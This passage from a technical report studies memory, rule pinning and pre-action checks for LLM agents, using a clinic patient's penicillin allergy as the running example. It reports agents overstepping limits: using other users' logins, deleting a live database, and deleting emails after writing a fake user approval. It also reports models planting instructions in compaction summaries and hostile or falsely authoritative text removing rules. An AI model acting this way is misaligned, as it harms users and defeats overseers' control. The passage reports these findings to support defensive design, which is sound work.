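Splitting one entity across different names leaves old facts in place. Suppose one triple lists Doe's allergy under "penicillin" and another under "Pen VK", an abbreviation for a common form of the drug. The allergist's result refutes the first, but the second keeps producing warnings. Murshed found that a system that matched exact names put the current fact first 97% of the time when every statement used a person's full name, but only 17% of the time when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard".

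Giving the system a list of alternative names raised this to 78%, and applying the list to the question as well raised it to 91%. Real conversation is harder than this test, because Murshed generated the short forms by rule and didn't test pronouns. In medicine, standard drug codes can handle much of the name matching, provided that the software converts each name to its code both when it stores a fact and when it searches.

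Merging two patients' records is more dangerous. If the clinic has two patients called John Doe, one man's negative test could cancel the other's real allergy. The harness should take the patient number from the record that the doctor has open, and ask when it has only a name. Marking old facts instead of overwriting them also lets staff separate the two histories afterwards.

### Keeping one person's facts out of another's prompt

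Even with correct labels, a search can return somebody else's facts. Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a shared memory of 763 logins belonging to 99 simulated users in *Whose Credential Is It?*. When an agent needed an app for one user, the top five search results included another user's login 84.7% of the time.

The agents rarely used these logins. In a 60-task test, DeepSeek acted in the wrong account in none of the tasks when the notes described earlier sessions, and in three when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user. Misuse became common when So and colleagues removed the user's own login for an app and presented another person's as the user's. Seven models then used the wrong login in 80–94% of runs and changed the other person's account in up to 43%. This was a deliberate stress test, so these rates don't estimate how often misuse happens in practice.

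Naming the owner in each note cut misuse from 92 of 305 runs to one, but a wrong name brought much of it back. Similarly, a triple that names Doe gives the model a chance to notice that the fact doesn't belong to the current patient, but a wrong name makes misuse more likely.

Storing each user's data separately stopped other people's logins from reaching the prompt, whereas labels only reduce misuse. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which filtering by owner, or checking ownership after retrieval, also blocked this kind of leak.

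Commercial products mostly separate memory by account. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), ChatGPT and Claude tie each memory to one user's account, and Mem0 filters by user, agent, session and app. Separating by account wouldn't keep the facts about Garner's patients apart, because the user is the doctor and the facts would all be in the doctor's account. The clinic has to separate them by patient number.

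### Misleading memories

A store can also do harm when every entry concerns the right person and looks reasonable. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with a mixture of correct and misleading memories. Most of the misleading memories, such as a note that coffee had relieved a user's migraine, were partly true but left out a warning. The benchmark has 108 questions on subjects such as health, finance and food safety, and 83 tasks in which an agent uses tools. Each case has three rounds, and the model's answer in one round becomes a memory for the next.

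On the questions, the misleading memories made unsafe answers much more common. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe answer 27% of the time in the first round without memory and 67% with it. Qwen3-32B's rate rose from 51% to 85%. GPT-5.2 judged the answers and counted failing to warn about a risk as unsafe, so these figures cover more than directly harmful advice.

The tool tasks don't support the same conclusion, because they were hard to do safely even without memory. Xie and colleagues tested two models that way, and both failed about as often as they did with memory, at 77–78% in the first round.

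Errors did not build up by themselves either. The average failure rate on the questions was 76% in the first round and 75% in the third. It rose from 76% to 86% when simulated users praised risky answers and criticised cautious ones. A medical assistant could face similar pressure, since patients may prefer a confident answer to a referral.

Xie and colleagues also tried two remedies. The table gives average failure rates in the first round.

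| Remedy | Questions | Tool tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| Instruction to check memories critically | 56% | 72% |
| Tool for correcting memories | 38% | 69% |

For the questions, the correction tool came with web search, so some of the improvement may have come from looking up the facts. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

### Who can write to the store

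Anyone who can write to the store can influence what the model does later. In R-Memory, this isn't limited to the clinic's staff, because a patient's remark, a pasted letter or the assistant's own earlier answer could become a stored fact. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some models in training had written unauthorised instructions into compaction summaries and sometimes followed them in later contexts (Popular AI, *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves*, 2026).

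Provenance, a record of where each fact came from, helps people and software decide how far to trust that fact. HL7's allergy format has fields for who supplied the information and when. Flynt's system, Tenure, also labels each entry as stated, inferred or exploratory. It would label "anaphylaxis" in Doe's record as inferred. The harness, not the model, should record the source, because a model that invents a fact could also invent its source.

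Staff who had to review every new triple would probably stop reading them carefully. Molloy and colleagues cite research in which clinicians overrode more than 80% of allergy alerts, including over 70% of those about potentially life-threatening reactions. Review is more useful if the clinic reserves it for changes that remove protection.

A new allergy can enter the graph immediately as "unconfirmed", the status HL7 recommends when the cause of a reaction is uncertain, so that safety checks can still use it. Refuting an allergy or adding "no known allergies" should require a clinician's approval. The database should block the extraction model from doing either, because a model may not follow an instruction in its prompt. Some false allergies will still get in, so unconfirmed entries need regular review.

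### The privacy cost

A health fact in a permanent store remains available to anyone who later gains access. The safeguards above increase the amount of data, because they require the clinic to keep refuted allergies, source sentences and the names of the people who supplied them. To delete a fact at a patient's request, the clinic must then find the triple, its source, the full conversation and any summaries or embeddings that software made from them.

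People also disagree about what is private. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes a test of shared memory whose privacy labels come from individual survey responses, so the same kind of fact can be private for one user and not for another. A fixed schema that marks all allergies as shareable and all diagnoses as private would go against some patients' preferences.

Garner's action table can limit exposure by keeping unneeded facts out of the prompt, such as Doe's medical history when someone is rescheduling his appointment. This conflicts with the safer default of fetching every safety fact when no row matches. In the earlier rule for deciding when to run a lookup, the privacy risk adds to $C$, the penalty for including a fact needlessly. The increase is small for a penicillin allergy but could be considerable for an HIV medicine that interacts with other drugs.

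A clinic that already keeps an electronic allergy list could avoid some of these problems by having the harness query that list directly. A second copy in a graph gives data another place to leak from, and it would still contain Doe's allergy after the allergist had corrected the original. But existing lists have gaps too. Molloy and colleagues report that 30–50% of allergy entries lack the details needed to judge the risk. The extraction model could help by proposing additions from conversation for a clinician to approve.

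## Keeping critical facts in every prompt instead of retrieving them

A clinic's harness could keep a short list of critical facts and constraints, including Doe's allergy, outside the conversation and insert the whole list in every prompt. This needs no classifier or similarity score, so a listed fact can't be left out because a search ranked it too low. In InMind, the test that included the macaron request, putting a user profile in every prompt worked far better than ordinary memory searches. But the list still has to contain the right items, and the model has to be able to follow them.

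### Pinning a rule

Chen tested pinning as a remedy for rules lost in compaction. The harness copies the rule word for word into a protected list, reinserts it after every compaction and checks that it is still in the context. Violations fell from 30% to 0% across all seven models. They stayed at 0% when the conversation contained hostile text designed to get the rule left out of the summary, because the pinned copy doesn't depend on the summary. The pinned rule took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token conversation.

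Chen also gave three of the models tasks that the rules allowed, such as emailing a colleague inside the company or buying something below the spending limit. They completed 99% of these tasks with the rule pinned and 90% with the rule in the full conversation, so pinning didn't make them refuse everything.

A system message protected the rule equally well, but users usually can't write one, and many rules are first given during the conversation. Chen also tried telling the model to treat outside content as untrusted. Violations stayed at 43%, about the same as with no defence, because the warning doesn't restore a deleted rule.

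Chen states two main limits. One is that the harness can pin only what it can quote. If a doctor keeps correcting the model for using brand names but never says "use generic names", the harness has no sentence to pin. Doe's allergy is easy to quote, so this limit matters less for him.

The other limit is that a false claim of authority can lead the model to break a rule that is still in its prompt. When a recent message falsely claimed to come from the system's operator and withdrew the rule, violations rose to 17%. Labelling the rule as one that the conversation couldn't override only reduced violations to 10%. Chen concludes that genuine changes to a rule need a route outside the text the model reads. In a clinic, this could be a button in the records software that only staff can press.

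### A small model that fills the list

Pinning protects only the rules that reach the list. Wang and colleagues built an extractor to find those rules, using the small model Qwen3.5-9B without extra training. It reads each user message along with the assistant's previous reply, to interpret phrases like "do that going forward", and the current list, to avoid duplicates. If an instruction would still apply after the user changed the subject, the extractor adds it to the list as one sentence. After compaction, the harness places the list below the summary.

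The table gives percentages averaged over the compaction methods that Wang and colleagues tested.

| Conversation | Constraints kept by summary | Constraints kept by extractor | Compliance with summary alone | Compliance with summary and list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions | 11.6 | 93.7 | 54.4 | 96.2 |
| Research tasks | 5.4 | 95.1 | 53.7 | 96.3 |
| Chats | 1.1 | 90.3 | 53.9 | 93.4 |

Compliance here means choosing the correct one of two answers. The model did this about half the time without the constraint, so 54% compliance is close to guessing. Adding the list brought compliance to within about two percentage points of the level reached when the researchers inserted the exact constraint themselves.

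The extractor also kept far more constraints than a summariser told to preserve them. A likely reason is that it reads one message at a time, instead of searching 100,000 tokens for rules while also summarising the work. The extractor took at most 13 seconds in total to process a chat with about 257 user messages, and that time would be spread over the conversation.

The extractor did worst on constraints on actions, such as waiting for approval before making a change. It kept 88% of these on average and 83% in the chats, so it would miss an instruction like Summer Yue's about one time in six in a long chat. The scores measure only whether the planted constraint reached the list, not how many one-off requests the extractor added by mistake.

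The wording of the extractor's prompt is a bigger problem for Doe. The prompt excludes background facts that don't imply a constraint on behaviour, so the extractor might skip "I am severely allergic to penicillin", which describes a patient and includes no instruction for the assistant. A clinic could rewrite the prompt so that the extractor captures medical facts, but it would then have to measure the extractor's accuracy again.

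An extractor that reads only user messages is more secure, because a web page or an email can't add a rule. But it would miss an allergy that appears only in a result from the clinic's database, so the harness should take such facts directly from the patient's record.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, recommend a similar design with an added check. The harness extracts a list of constraints from trusted user messages before the agent reads any outside material. After each compaction, a model checks whether the summary contains every constraint on the list. If one is missing, ordinary code either blocks the summary or repairs it. Hostile text could still mislead the checking model, so they also advise saving its prompt and answer for later inspection.

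Compaction can leave the user's messages intact and shorten only tool results. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment on programming tasks in which a harness replaced old tool results with short placeholders. Agents solved as many problems as they did with summaries, at lower cost. This approach saves little space in a conversation that consists mostly of the user's messages.

### Adaptive Focus Memory

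Cruz (2025), in *Adaptive Focus Memory for Language Models*, tested an idea close to pinning on an allergy. The system includes each past message in full, as a short summary or as a placeholder. A model first labels the message critical, relevant or trivial. The system then computes a score from its similarity to the current request, $\text{sim}$, and its age in turns, $k$:

$$s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if critical} \\ \text{sim} \times (0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.5^{k/12}) & \text{if relevant} \\ \text{sim} \times 0.25 \times 0.5^{k/12} & \text{if trivial} \end{cases}$$

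Negative similarities count as zero. A message stays in full if it scores at least 0.45 and becomes a summary if it scores at least 0.25 but less than 0.45.

The label matters most. A critical message scores 1 no matter how old it is. A relevant message from 24 turns ago needs a similarity of at least 0.9 to stay in full, and a trivial one can never score high enough. Even a critical message can lose its full text if the prompt has no room for it, so the system doesn't guarantee that an allergy will stay in the prompt.

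In the main test, a user planning a trip to Thailand mentions a severe peanut allergy, talks about other things and then asks what to eat. The answer passed only if it mentioned the allergy and treated it seriously. Adaptive Focus Memory passed 25 of 30 runs, while three simpler methods passed none. Without the labels, Adaptive Focus Memory also passed none.

The choice of baselines weakens the comparison. One baseline sent the model only the latest message, so the model couldn't have known about the allergy. The other two sent final prompts averaging about 34 tokens, or roughly 25 words, compared with 286 tokens for Adaptive Focus Memory. Cruz writes that those two often still contained the allergy, which is hard to reconcile with such short prompts. No baseline sent the full conversation, although its roughly 25 earlier messages would have fitted easily in a normal context window.

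In the second scenario, a user asks early on for advice that complies with US tax law and later asks for help hiding income. Every method passed all 30 runs, including the one that sent only the final request, because the model refuses such requests anyway. The scenario therefore doesn't test memory. Both scenarios are scripted, and Cruz ran them only on GPT-4o mini, an older model.

The experiment is a small demonstration of pinning. With Adaptive Focus Memory, the successful system, the final prompt contained one earlier message in full and 24 placeholders. A harness could probably get a similar result by putting "The user has a severe peanut allergy" at the top of each prompt, without scoring every message. The graded reply took 21 seconds with Adaptive Focus Memory and 4 to 11 seconds with the other methods.

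### Checking that the whole list fits

A pinned list can fail if the harness leaves part of it out to save space. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies how a rule can disappear, become weaker or end up attached to the wrong thing while the harness assembles a prompt. For example, "delete artifacts only if verification succeeds" might become "clean up artifacts when appropriate".

Santos-Grueiro replayed recorded sessions from two agent frameworks, AutoGen and OpenHands, at about 2,000 points where the agent was about to act. The replays placed a rule either in a protected part of the prompt or in an ordinary early message, and varied the amount of other text. The protected rule survived every time, even with three times as much text as the space allowed. In OpenHands, the rule in an ordinary message survived until the text filled the space. After that, it was always lost or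 weakened in two of the three settings. The original sessions filled at most 11% of the space, so these results don't show how often rules disappear in normal use.

In another test, the rules could be too long for the space reserved for them. The table shows the results for 48 such cases.

| What the harness inserts | Model ran with rules missing | Harness stopped |
|---|---|---|
| All rules, as far as they fit | 48 | 0 |
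| Only applicable rules, as far as they fit | 25 | 0 |
| Only applicable rules, with some extra space | 20 | 0 |
| All rules, after checking that they fit | 0 | 48 |
| Only applicable rules, after checking that they fit | 0 | 25 |

Before calling the model, the harness counts the tokens in the rules that apply and stops if they don't all fit. It can then request more space, split the task or alert a person. Santos-Grueiro also describes a more elaborate design but found no measured advantage over inserting the exact rules and checking that they fit.

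To decide which rules apply, the harness can look at what the agent is able to do instead of how the user worded the request:

$$A = \bigcup_{a \in C} \text{Rules}(a)$$

Here $C$ is the set of actions that the agent's tools allow, and $A$ contains every rule that governs any of them. Yue's agent had a tool for deleting emails, so her ban on deletion would have been in every prompt, even though she had asked only for suggestions. Choosing rules this way avoids the classifier in Garner's design, but it includes some rules that turn out not to matter.

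Losing a rule doesn't always lead to a violation. In a separate test of 90 runs with five models, Santos-Grueiro recorded no attempt at a forbidden action, although the rule was missing or damaged in 20 of the runs. Chen's models often broke rules they had never received, but their sessions ended with a request that violated the rule. Santos-Grueiro's requests were neutral, and the tool descriptions hinted at the rules.

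### How many items fit

If each item takes $t$ tokens and the list may use a share $s$ of a context window of $L$ tokens, the number of items that fit is

$$N = \frac{sL}{t}$$

At Chen's 47 tokens per rule, 1% of a million-token window holds 212 rules. A list of 200 rules would take 9,400 tokens, which is less than 1% of that window but 35% of the 27,000-token window reported for free ChatGPT users.

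The harness resends the list with every call, so each call adds to the cost. Zahn and Chana's figures imply a price of about $3 per million tokens. At that rate, 200 rules would cost just under three cents per call, or about $2.80 for an agent that makes 100 calls. A list of 30 facts about one patient would take 1,410 tokens and cost less than half a cent per call.

A whole clinic's records don't fit in a context window. If 5,000 patients each had ten critical facts, the list would take 2.35 million tokens, more than twice the largest windows described earlier. Even if the list fit, including it would expose every patient's health data in every prompt. The harness therefore needs to look up the patient, but it can then include all of that patient's allergies without searching among them.

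### How many items a model can follow

A list that fits in the context window can still contain more rules than the model can follow. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay, such as a required opening word or a list of forbidden words. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. With 80 rules, no model obeyed every rule in more than 2% of essays, although two of the models had million-token windows.

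When there are many rules, a model can follow each one most of the time and still break at least one in most essays. If the model obeyed or broke each rule independently, and 24% of its essays followed all 40 rules, it would be following each rule about 96.5% of the time, because 0.965⁴⁰ is about 0.24. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports the same pattern in other tests, where the share of answers that obey every rule falls steadily as rules are added, while accuracy per rule falls less.

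Compliance with individual rules eventually falls as the number of rules grows. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews a 2025 test that asked 20 models to include up to 500 specified words in a business report. When given all 500, the best model included 68%. In Kutomanov's own test, GPT-4o mini replaced words in a meaningless text according to a list, and could handle about 37 replacement rules at 95% accuracy.

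Two other experiments found no harm from a longer list. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told coding agents to begin every function with a specific comment and varied the length of the surrounding instruction file from 25 to 500 lines. Across 1,650 sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, neither the file's length nor the instruction's position had a detectable effect. Chen found no violations when the relevant rule was on a list with 15 others.

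These results are compatible if the difficulty depends mainly on how many rules affect the same reply. All of Eliav's rules applied to one essay, whereas McMillan measured one instruction and Chen's requests tested one rule at a time. A prescription for Doe might involve three or four of the facts on his list, which is closer to McMillan's and Chen's easier tests. Eliav's test is more like a long reply that must satisfy dozens of rules about format, tone and content.

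Rules that depend on each other are harder to follow. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 65 office tasks governed by company handbooks of about 8,000 to 79,000 tokens, and a trial passed only if the agent met every requirement. The best of 30 model configurations, using Claude Fable 5, passed 36.2% of trials. Allowing one mistake roughly doubled the leading scores. The shortest handbooks were about as long as the list of 200 rules, but the agents also had to find the handbook, read it and combine rules from different sections, so the low scores can't be attributed to length alone.

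Where the harness puts the list also matters. Kutomanov describes a 2024 experiment in which repeating all the requirements at the end of a conversation added 22 points to the share that models followed. But Eliav found that moving 160 rules from the system message to the user's message improved compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and reduced it by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash. A developer has to test the position with the model that will use the list.

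### Rules that conflict or expire

McMillan also added a second file with an instruction not to put such comments inside functions. This made no detectable difference to how often the agent added the required comment. The conflict still mattered, because every function with the required comment broke the second rule. If one item on a clinic's list requires the shortest possible reply and another requires an explanation of every drug warning, the model will also have to neglect one. A person should settle such conflicts before the list reaches the model.

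Conflicts also arise when an instruction expires. Wang and colleagues' extractor adds new constraints to the list but has no way to remove old ones, so it would have kept Yue's instruction to wait even if she had later written "go ahead and delete them". Each entry therefore needs a date, a source and a status, as the facts about Doe's allergy test did.

The harness also has to check who is allowed to change an entry. Panavas and colleagues found that agents often obeyed a plausible request from inside the simulated company even when the sender had no authority under the handbook to make it. Some tasks included genuine changes by the handbook's author, so an agent that rejected every change would fail too.

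Shah and Kathrotia recommend recording approvals outside the prompt, each with its own number and a count of how often the agent has used it. Yue's approval of one batch of deletions could then authorise that batch and nothing else. The model wouldn't have to infer from the conversation whether "go ahead" still applied an hour later.

### What to pin and what to look up

A clinic can combine the two methods by pinning whatever always applies and looking up whatever depends on the patient or the action.

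| Item | When it enters the prompt | How the harness selects it |
|---|---|---|
| "Ask before changing a prescription" | Always | Fixed list |
| "Do not delete anything until I confirm" | Until the user confirms | Fixed list with a status |
| Doe's allergies | While Doe's record is open | Patient number |
| How to prepare Doe for a scan | When someone orders that scan | Patient number and action |
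| Amoxicillin is a penicillin | When Doe's allergy makes it relevant | Link in the graph |

When the doctor opens Doe's record, the harness uses Doe's patient number to fetch all his safety facts and pins them in every prompt, however the doctor words the request. When the doctor opens another patient's record, the harness replaces Doe's facts with that patient's, so one patient's allergy doesn't appear on another's list. With 20 clinic rules and 30 facts about Doe, the pinned text would take about 2,350 tokens, or 15% of a 16,000-token window.

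The action table then holds only bulkier, less critical information, such as scan instructions. A request for baking ideas would no longer depend on the table having a row for food, because Doe's nut allergy would already be in the prompt.

Most of this can be done without a graph, because the clinic's existing allergy record could supply Doe's list. A graph is still useful for linking drugs such as amoxicillin to their families, so that the harness can name those drugs in the pinned warning before the doctor asks for an antibiotic.

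## Whether the model acts on the fact, and checks outside the model

Putting Doe's allergy in the prompt protects him only if the model then avoids penicillin. The inbox experiment gives reason to doubt that it will. Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction to wait for approval immediately after compaction. Sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 in 100 to 13, but the instruction was in the agent's context in all 13. In one of them, the agent wrote a statement that resembled the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked the user to confirm and called the delete function at the same time, eventually deleting eight emails. The function ran whenever the model called it, so the instruction in the prompt was the only safeguard.

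### Facts that models recall but don't apply

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, measured this gap with 1,000 facts about invented users, including allergies and other health conditions. For each fact, they asked a direct question, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?", and separately made a request whose answer should take the fact into account, such as planning a spring picnic. A reply to the request passed if it accounted for the fact better than a reply from the same model without any memory.

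The best of 16 systems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its context window, acted on about two-thirds of the facts it could recall. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16% with the whole history and 55% when Mem0 supplied short extracted facts instead. The rate was lowest for health facts, and Feng and colleagues suggest this is because using them takes more specialised knowledge, such as the link between pollen and a picnic in a field.

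They then examined 722 cases in which the Mem0 system recalled a fact but didn't act on it. Giving GPT-4o-mini the original passage of conversation fixed 31% of these. A plain statement, such as "This user has a pollen allergy", fixed another 53%. This is good evidence for Garner's idea of putting a short, explicit warning in the prompt. But in the remaining 117 cases (16%), the model didn't act on even the plain statement. These are about 6% of all the facts the system had recalled. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and newer ones would probably do better.

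Models also overlook stated facts when prescribing. *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,547 multiple-choice questions about what to prescribe, based on hospital records, with wrong options that only the patient's own details could rule out. The best of 16 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, picked exactly the right set of orders only 46% of the time. Some errors came from failing to draw a medical conclusion from the patient's results, but even leading models sometimes overlooked information stated in the prompt. The score doesn't separate these two kinds of error, so it doesn't show how often a model would miss an allergy.

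Models also have trouble when a fact changes. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested agents on office tasks in which a user had revised an earlier value, such as an agreed refund. The retrieved text contained the current value in 55 cases, but the agent used it in only 30. The search often returned the old value too, without showing which was newer, so the 45% failure rate includes cases where the agent couldn't tell which value was current as well as cases where it ignored the current value.

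*Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine. Across 28 models, average accuracy fell from 63.6% on ordinary drug-safety questions to 45.1% when a change in the patient's details altered whether a safety rule applied. The models did well when a detail pointed to a familiar danger, which suggests they may handle Doe's original allergy correctly. But when a detail should have narrowed or cancelled a warning, they did badly, often mentioning the detail in their explanations without changing their answers. A model might therefore read that an allergist has ruled out Doe's allergy and still avoid penicillin.

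Models can break requirements that are still in their context, even in short conversations. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026), the conversations were kept to six turns, with the requirements in the context throughout. The user kept asking for more novelty or another component. Human raters found a broken requirement in 37% of the resulting proposals, compared with 8% of those written in one go, although the models could still restate the requirements.

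The measured rate at which models broke requirements they could restate depended heavily on which model judged the proposals. For GPT-5.4, the rate was 8% when Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge and 42% when GPT-5.4 was. In most of the cases Opus counted, the model had stretched a requirement rather than plainly broken it. The human figures are therefore the better guide.

*Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026), however, reports that models use a passage about who must not take a drug as well as they use one about what the drug treats. Without such a passage they are less reliable on who must not take it, because ordinary text mentions dangers less often than uses. Larger models were 18.3 points more accurate on what drugs treat but only 5 points more accurate on who should avoid them. A warning in the prompt is therefore well worth including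 because it makes a dangerous prescription less likely, but a clinic that needs to rule one out also needs a safeguard that works even if the model ignores the warning.

### A check before the action runs

The stored fact can also go to an ordinary program that checks each action before it takes effect. Baracaldo, who also worked on the inbox experiment, argues for this approach in *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) and calls a rule that exists only in a prompt "Pretty Please" enforcement. In one example, a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite clear instructions not to change anything. Database permissions could have prevented this by blocking the command.

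The design comes from access control, the part of computer security that decides who may do what. One component intercepts every attempted action, and another compares the action with the rules and allows or refuses it. The rules are in a separate store, so staff can update them without rewriting the application. Baracaldo still recommends describing the rules to the model to help it plan sensibly, but advises against relying on that description to enforce them.

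In Doe's case, the check would work like this:

1. The model calls the clinic's prescribing function with patient number JD001 and the drug amoxicillin.
2. The harness holds the call and converts the drug's name to a standard code.
3. The check finds that Doe has an active allergy to penicillins and that amoxicillin is one.
4. The harness refuses the call and returns the reason to the model.
5. The model proposes another drug, which goes through the same check.

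For a patient $e$ and a drug $d$, the decision is

$$g(e, d) = \begin{cases} \text{block} & \text{if } e \text{ has an active allergy to } d \text{ or its family} \\ \text{ask} & \text{if } e\text{'s allergy status is unknown} \\ \text{allow} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This rule does not use the model's text, so it blocks the order whether the model overlooked the warning, reasoned its way around it or never received it. The check also needs no classifier to detect that the request concerns medication, because the call to the prescribing function shows that. Of the five things that have to go right in R-Memory, the check removes the need for the model to heed the warning and most of the need to get the warning into the prompt, but it still depends on the first three. If nobody recorded Doe's allergy, or someone recorded it under another patient's number, the check will approve the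 amoxicillin.

A check can block a bad order, but it can't make the model suggest a good one. Once the allergist has ruled out Doe's allergy, the check will allow penicillin, but a model that still follows the old warning may never propose it.

The facts used in a check must come from a source the model can't write to. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. These checks use only facts from tool results and the user's messages, never the model's own claims. Such a check on the delete function would have stopped the agent that wrote its own approval in the inbox experiment, because the user had given none.

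### What checks do to an agent's results

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that blocking some of an agent's actions made it more useful in simulated airline customer service. The airline's tools carried out any properly formed request, even one that the written policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking that didn't qualify. In 78% of the failures they examined, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error.

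They added four short programs that read the database before each change and either allowed it or refused it with a reason. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the share of tasks completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, although they ran that test only once. The agents did better because a forbidden change would have spoiled the task, and a refusal gave them a chance to try something else.

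The checks had limited benefit. GPT-4o-mini still succeeded in only 33% of tasks where a check intervened at least once. Similar checks added little in a retail test, where the tools already blocked forbidden requests.

The four checks also varied widely in quality. The one on cancellations was right all 161 times it refused a request, and it produced nearly all of the improvement. Another was right only 5% of the time. Both were fixed programs that always gave the same answer to the same input, but this didn't guarantee accuracy, so Reddy and colleagues conclude that developers have to audit each check for false alarms.

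Their software also let a request through if a check crashed. That is reasonable in an experiment on bookings, but a clinic should hold the prescription until a person has looked at it.

### Checking a robot's route

SAFEHARNESS, the robot system by Xu and colleagues, applies the same idea to physical movement. The system measures a box around the obstacle and stores it outside the conversation, rather than relying on an instruction that the model could restate and then break. The model proposes a route as a series of points. If the gripper, or anything it holds, would pass within 12 centimetres of the obstacle or less than 5 centimetres above it, a program rejects the route and the model plans again. The program repeats the check before each stretch of movement, and a second component chooses a direction for grasping or releasing an object so that the gripper stays clear of the obstacle.

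The table gives the results with GPT-6 Astra over 32 simulated tasks, each run ten times, as percentages.

| Setup | Task completed | Obstacle untouched | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with stored skills | 50.0 | 34.4 | 18.8 |
| With safer grasping only | 56.9 | 49.4 | 39.4 |
| With checked routes only | 74.4 | 80.0 | 64.4 |
| Full SAFEHARNESS | 81.2 | 91.9 | 78.1 |

In 40 trials per system on a real robot arm with GPT-5.5, task completion rose from 27.5% to 65% and collision avoidance from 45% to 82.5%.

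With stored skills but no checks, GPT-6 Astra avoided the obstacle less often than GPT-5.5 did, so using a more capable model did not make up for the missing checks. The stored skills could also make the agent less likely to avoid the obstacle, because it had learned them in scenes without obstacles and replayed them unchanged.

The improvement doesn't come from the check alone, because SAFEHARNESS also gives the model a map of the scene and a planning procedure. The experiment didn't test these without the check. The comparison with AEGIS, an earlier system that alters unsafe movements as they happen, suggests that planning matters. AEGIS can stop a movement but can't propose a better route. The same robot policy completed 46% of the longest tasks with AEGIS and 54% without it. A prescribing check should likewise give the model the reason for refusing the drug.

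Even the full system touched the obstacle in 8% of runs. Its program tests only whether a route intersects the box, which is an approximate measurement of the obstacle. An allergy check can likewise be no more accurate than the record it reads.

### False alarms in hospital prescribing

Hospitals have used such checks for decades. When a doctor orders a drug, the prescribing software compares it with the patient's allergies and shows an alert if they match. The doctor can usually override the alert by choosing a reason from a menu. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, counted 101,492 allergy alerts at one large American hospital in 2023. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of them, and 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening.

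Most of these alerts were probably unnecessary. Only 9.7% concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest concerned a related one. In 70% of cases the patient had received the drug before, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded. Many recorded "allergies" are ordinary side effects. Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2015), in *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts*, found that 38% of the reactions behind a decade of opioid alerts were non-immune reactions such as an upset stomach.

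*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Clinicians overrode 46–95% of allergy alerts, and reviewers judged 63–100% of those overrides appropriate. Common reasons were that the patient had tolerated the drug before or that staff would monitor them. But in the two Saudi hospitals studied in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, allergy alerts were the type that clinicians most often overrode wrongly.

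Doctors may stop reading the alerts. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* describes alert fatigue, in which a doctor responds less to a kind of alert after seeing it repeatedly, and may then respond less to other kinds too. Physicians at the American hospital told Masud and colleagues that they often expect a false alert and pick a meaningless reason to dismiss it. They then dismiss the one alert in a hundred that matters in the same way.

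How much harm the alerts prevent is less clear. Masud and colleagues cite research in which prescribing software reduced medication errors in hospitals by up to 81%, but that figure covers all the software's functions. They also cite a sixfold increase in the risk of harm from a drug when a clinician wrongly overrides an alert. Only five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed measured such harm, and all five found that wrong overrides increased it. Some alerts are therefore useful warnings, even though most are noise.

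This experience applies to the check on Doe's amoxicillin. More than 95% of patients with a recorded penicillin allergy can take the drug safely, so a program that blocked it for all of them would prevent a reaction less than one time in twenty. That makes the check about as precise as the worst of the airline checks. The rule that connects amoxicillin to penicillin is also a related-drug rule, the type that caused about 90% of the American hospital's alerts. Linking more drug families in the graph will catch more real dangers but also raise more false alarms.

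A language model gives the clinic one advantage over older software, because the harness can send the refusal to the model first and the model can suggest another drug without interrupting anyone. But if no one is told, Doe may get a second-choice antibiotic for years because of a false entry that no one questions. The reply should therefore mention that his record ruled out amoxicillin and, if the allergy is unconfirmed, suggest a test.

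A block that the doctor can't dismiss with a click should be reserved for confirmed, severe allergies to the drug or a closely related one. Poly and colleagues note that such hard stops may reduce wrong overrides but need careful use. Even these blocks need an exception for emergencies. Baracaldo describes "break-the-glass" rules, under which an emergency doctor can open the record of a patient who isn't normally theirs. A clinic could similarly let a doctor override an allergy block under their own login and with a written reason, but the model should have no way to override it.

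### What a check can't cover

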